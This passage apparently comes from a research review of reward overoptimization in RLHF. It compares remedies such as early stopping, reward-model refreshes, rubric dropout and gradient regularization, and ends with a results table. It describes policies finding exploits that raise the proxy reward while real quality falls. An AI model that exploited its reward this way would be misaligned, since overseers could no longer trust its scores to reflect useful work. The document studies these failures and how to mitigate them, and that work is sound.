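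The method also protects poorly against an exploit that the proxy ranks first. In the earlier three-response example, the proxy gives the exploit 3, the good response 1 and the mediocre one 0. If the errors can add up to 4, the policy that minimizes worst-case regret still chooses the exploit 75% of the time. Even with no limit on the errors, it chooses the exploit a third of the time. The KL penalty kept the exploit at 1.3% when β was 1, because the reference model rarely wrote it. Wang and colleagues' proof that their method beats standard robust optimization assumes that the proxy ranks the responses correctly.

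### Changing the schedule

The simplest remedy is to train on the learned reward for less time, as DeepSeek did when it limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training. A short phase requires nothing extra, but it gives up any later improvement, and developers have to choose its length in advance. With early stopping, they choose the length during the run. This requires an independent quality signal and some training beyond the peak, and in a mixed run the best stopping point for chat may be too early for mathematics.

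Early stopping can improve the final score more than a new method does, though it can't raise the peak. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, the largest policy's ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and averaged 50.4 late in training. Keeping the best checkpoint would have gained 17 points, more than twice what dropout gained. Finding that checkpoint would have required the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge but graded only periodic samples.

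Retraining on the policy's new outputs targets the reward model's errors directly. Under Gao and colleagues' fitted law, retraining in $k$ stages would make gold reward peak $k$ times as high and at $k$ times the distance from the initial policy, provided that each new reward model is as reliable on the policy's current outputs as the first one was on the initial policy's outputs.

Baldo and colleagues tried one such refresh. Their method had already produced a list of exploits and thousands of responses that showed them. They used these to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring response free of listed exploits with a response containing at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, benchmark quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The policy had found mostly different exploits. The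 reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so this usual check reflected neither the repair nor the remaining weaknesses.

This suggests that a single refresh, or a single repair to a rubric, may not be enough. It doesn't fully test Gao and colleagues' prediction, which concerns repeated updates as one policy changes. The new labels also came from automated penalties and the old reward model, not from people. Fresh human comparisons might correct more, but the main drawbacks of this approach are having to collect them at every stage, retrain the reward model, and interrupt or restart the policy's training.

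### Which methods raise the peak?

The published comparisons answer this question for some methods but not for others:

| Method and comparison | Peak of gold reward | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization, against a KL penalty | 52.8% → 59.2% (AlpacaFarm) | 55.5% → 67.8% (judged GSM8K) |
| Reference resets, against a fixed reference | Higher than with any β tried (Pythia, 1 billion) | Not reported separately |
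| Rubric Dropout, against the full rubric | 67.5 → 69.8 (ResearchQA) | 50.4 → 57.4 |
| RubricArmor, against the best competing rubrics | Not reported | 22.8% → 24.3% (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
| Evolving penalties, against the reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.92 (counseling) | 3.37 → 3.80 |
| Robust regret, against GRPO | 1.27 → 1.43 | Not reported |
| Pessimistic reward model, against the original | Not reported | 32.0% → 39.2% (best-of-n) |

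There is good evidence that gradient regularization raises the peak, because every AlpacaFarm run was stopped early and the comparison is therefore between good checkpoints. With evolving penalties, the policy scored higher on both tasks even at the end of training than the unpenalized policy did at its best. Rubric Dropout helps mostly after the peak. Its largest increase in the peak in the main runs was 3.3 points, for the smallest policy on ResearchQA with about 30% of the criteria dropped, and that could be chance because each setting was run only once.

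Nearly all of these policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the one exception used only about 3 billion per token. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more, but they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters. A much larger model might learn exploits that did not appear in these experiments.

Few of the methods have been tested against each other. Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularization with resets, and Wang and colleagues compared robust regret with older remedies. Neither group tested the other's method, a changing rubric, or penalties written during training. A method that works in one setting may not work in another, since five of the remedies that Wang and colleagues tested had a lower peak than GRPO with no remedy.
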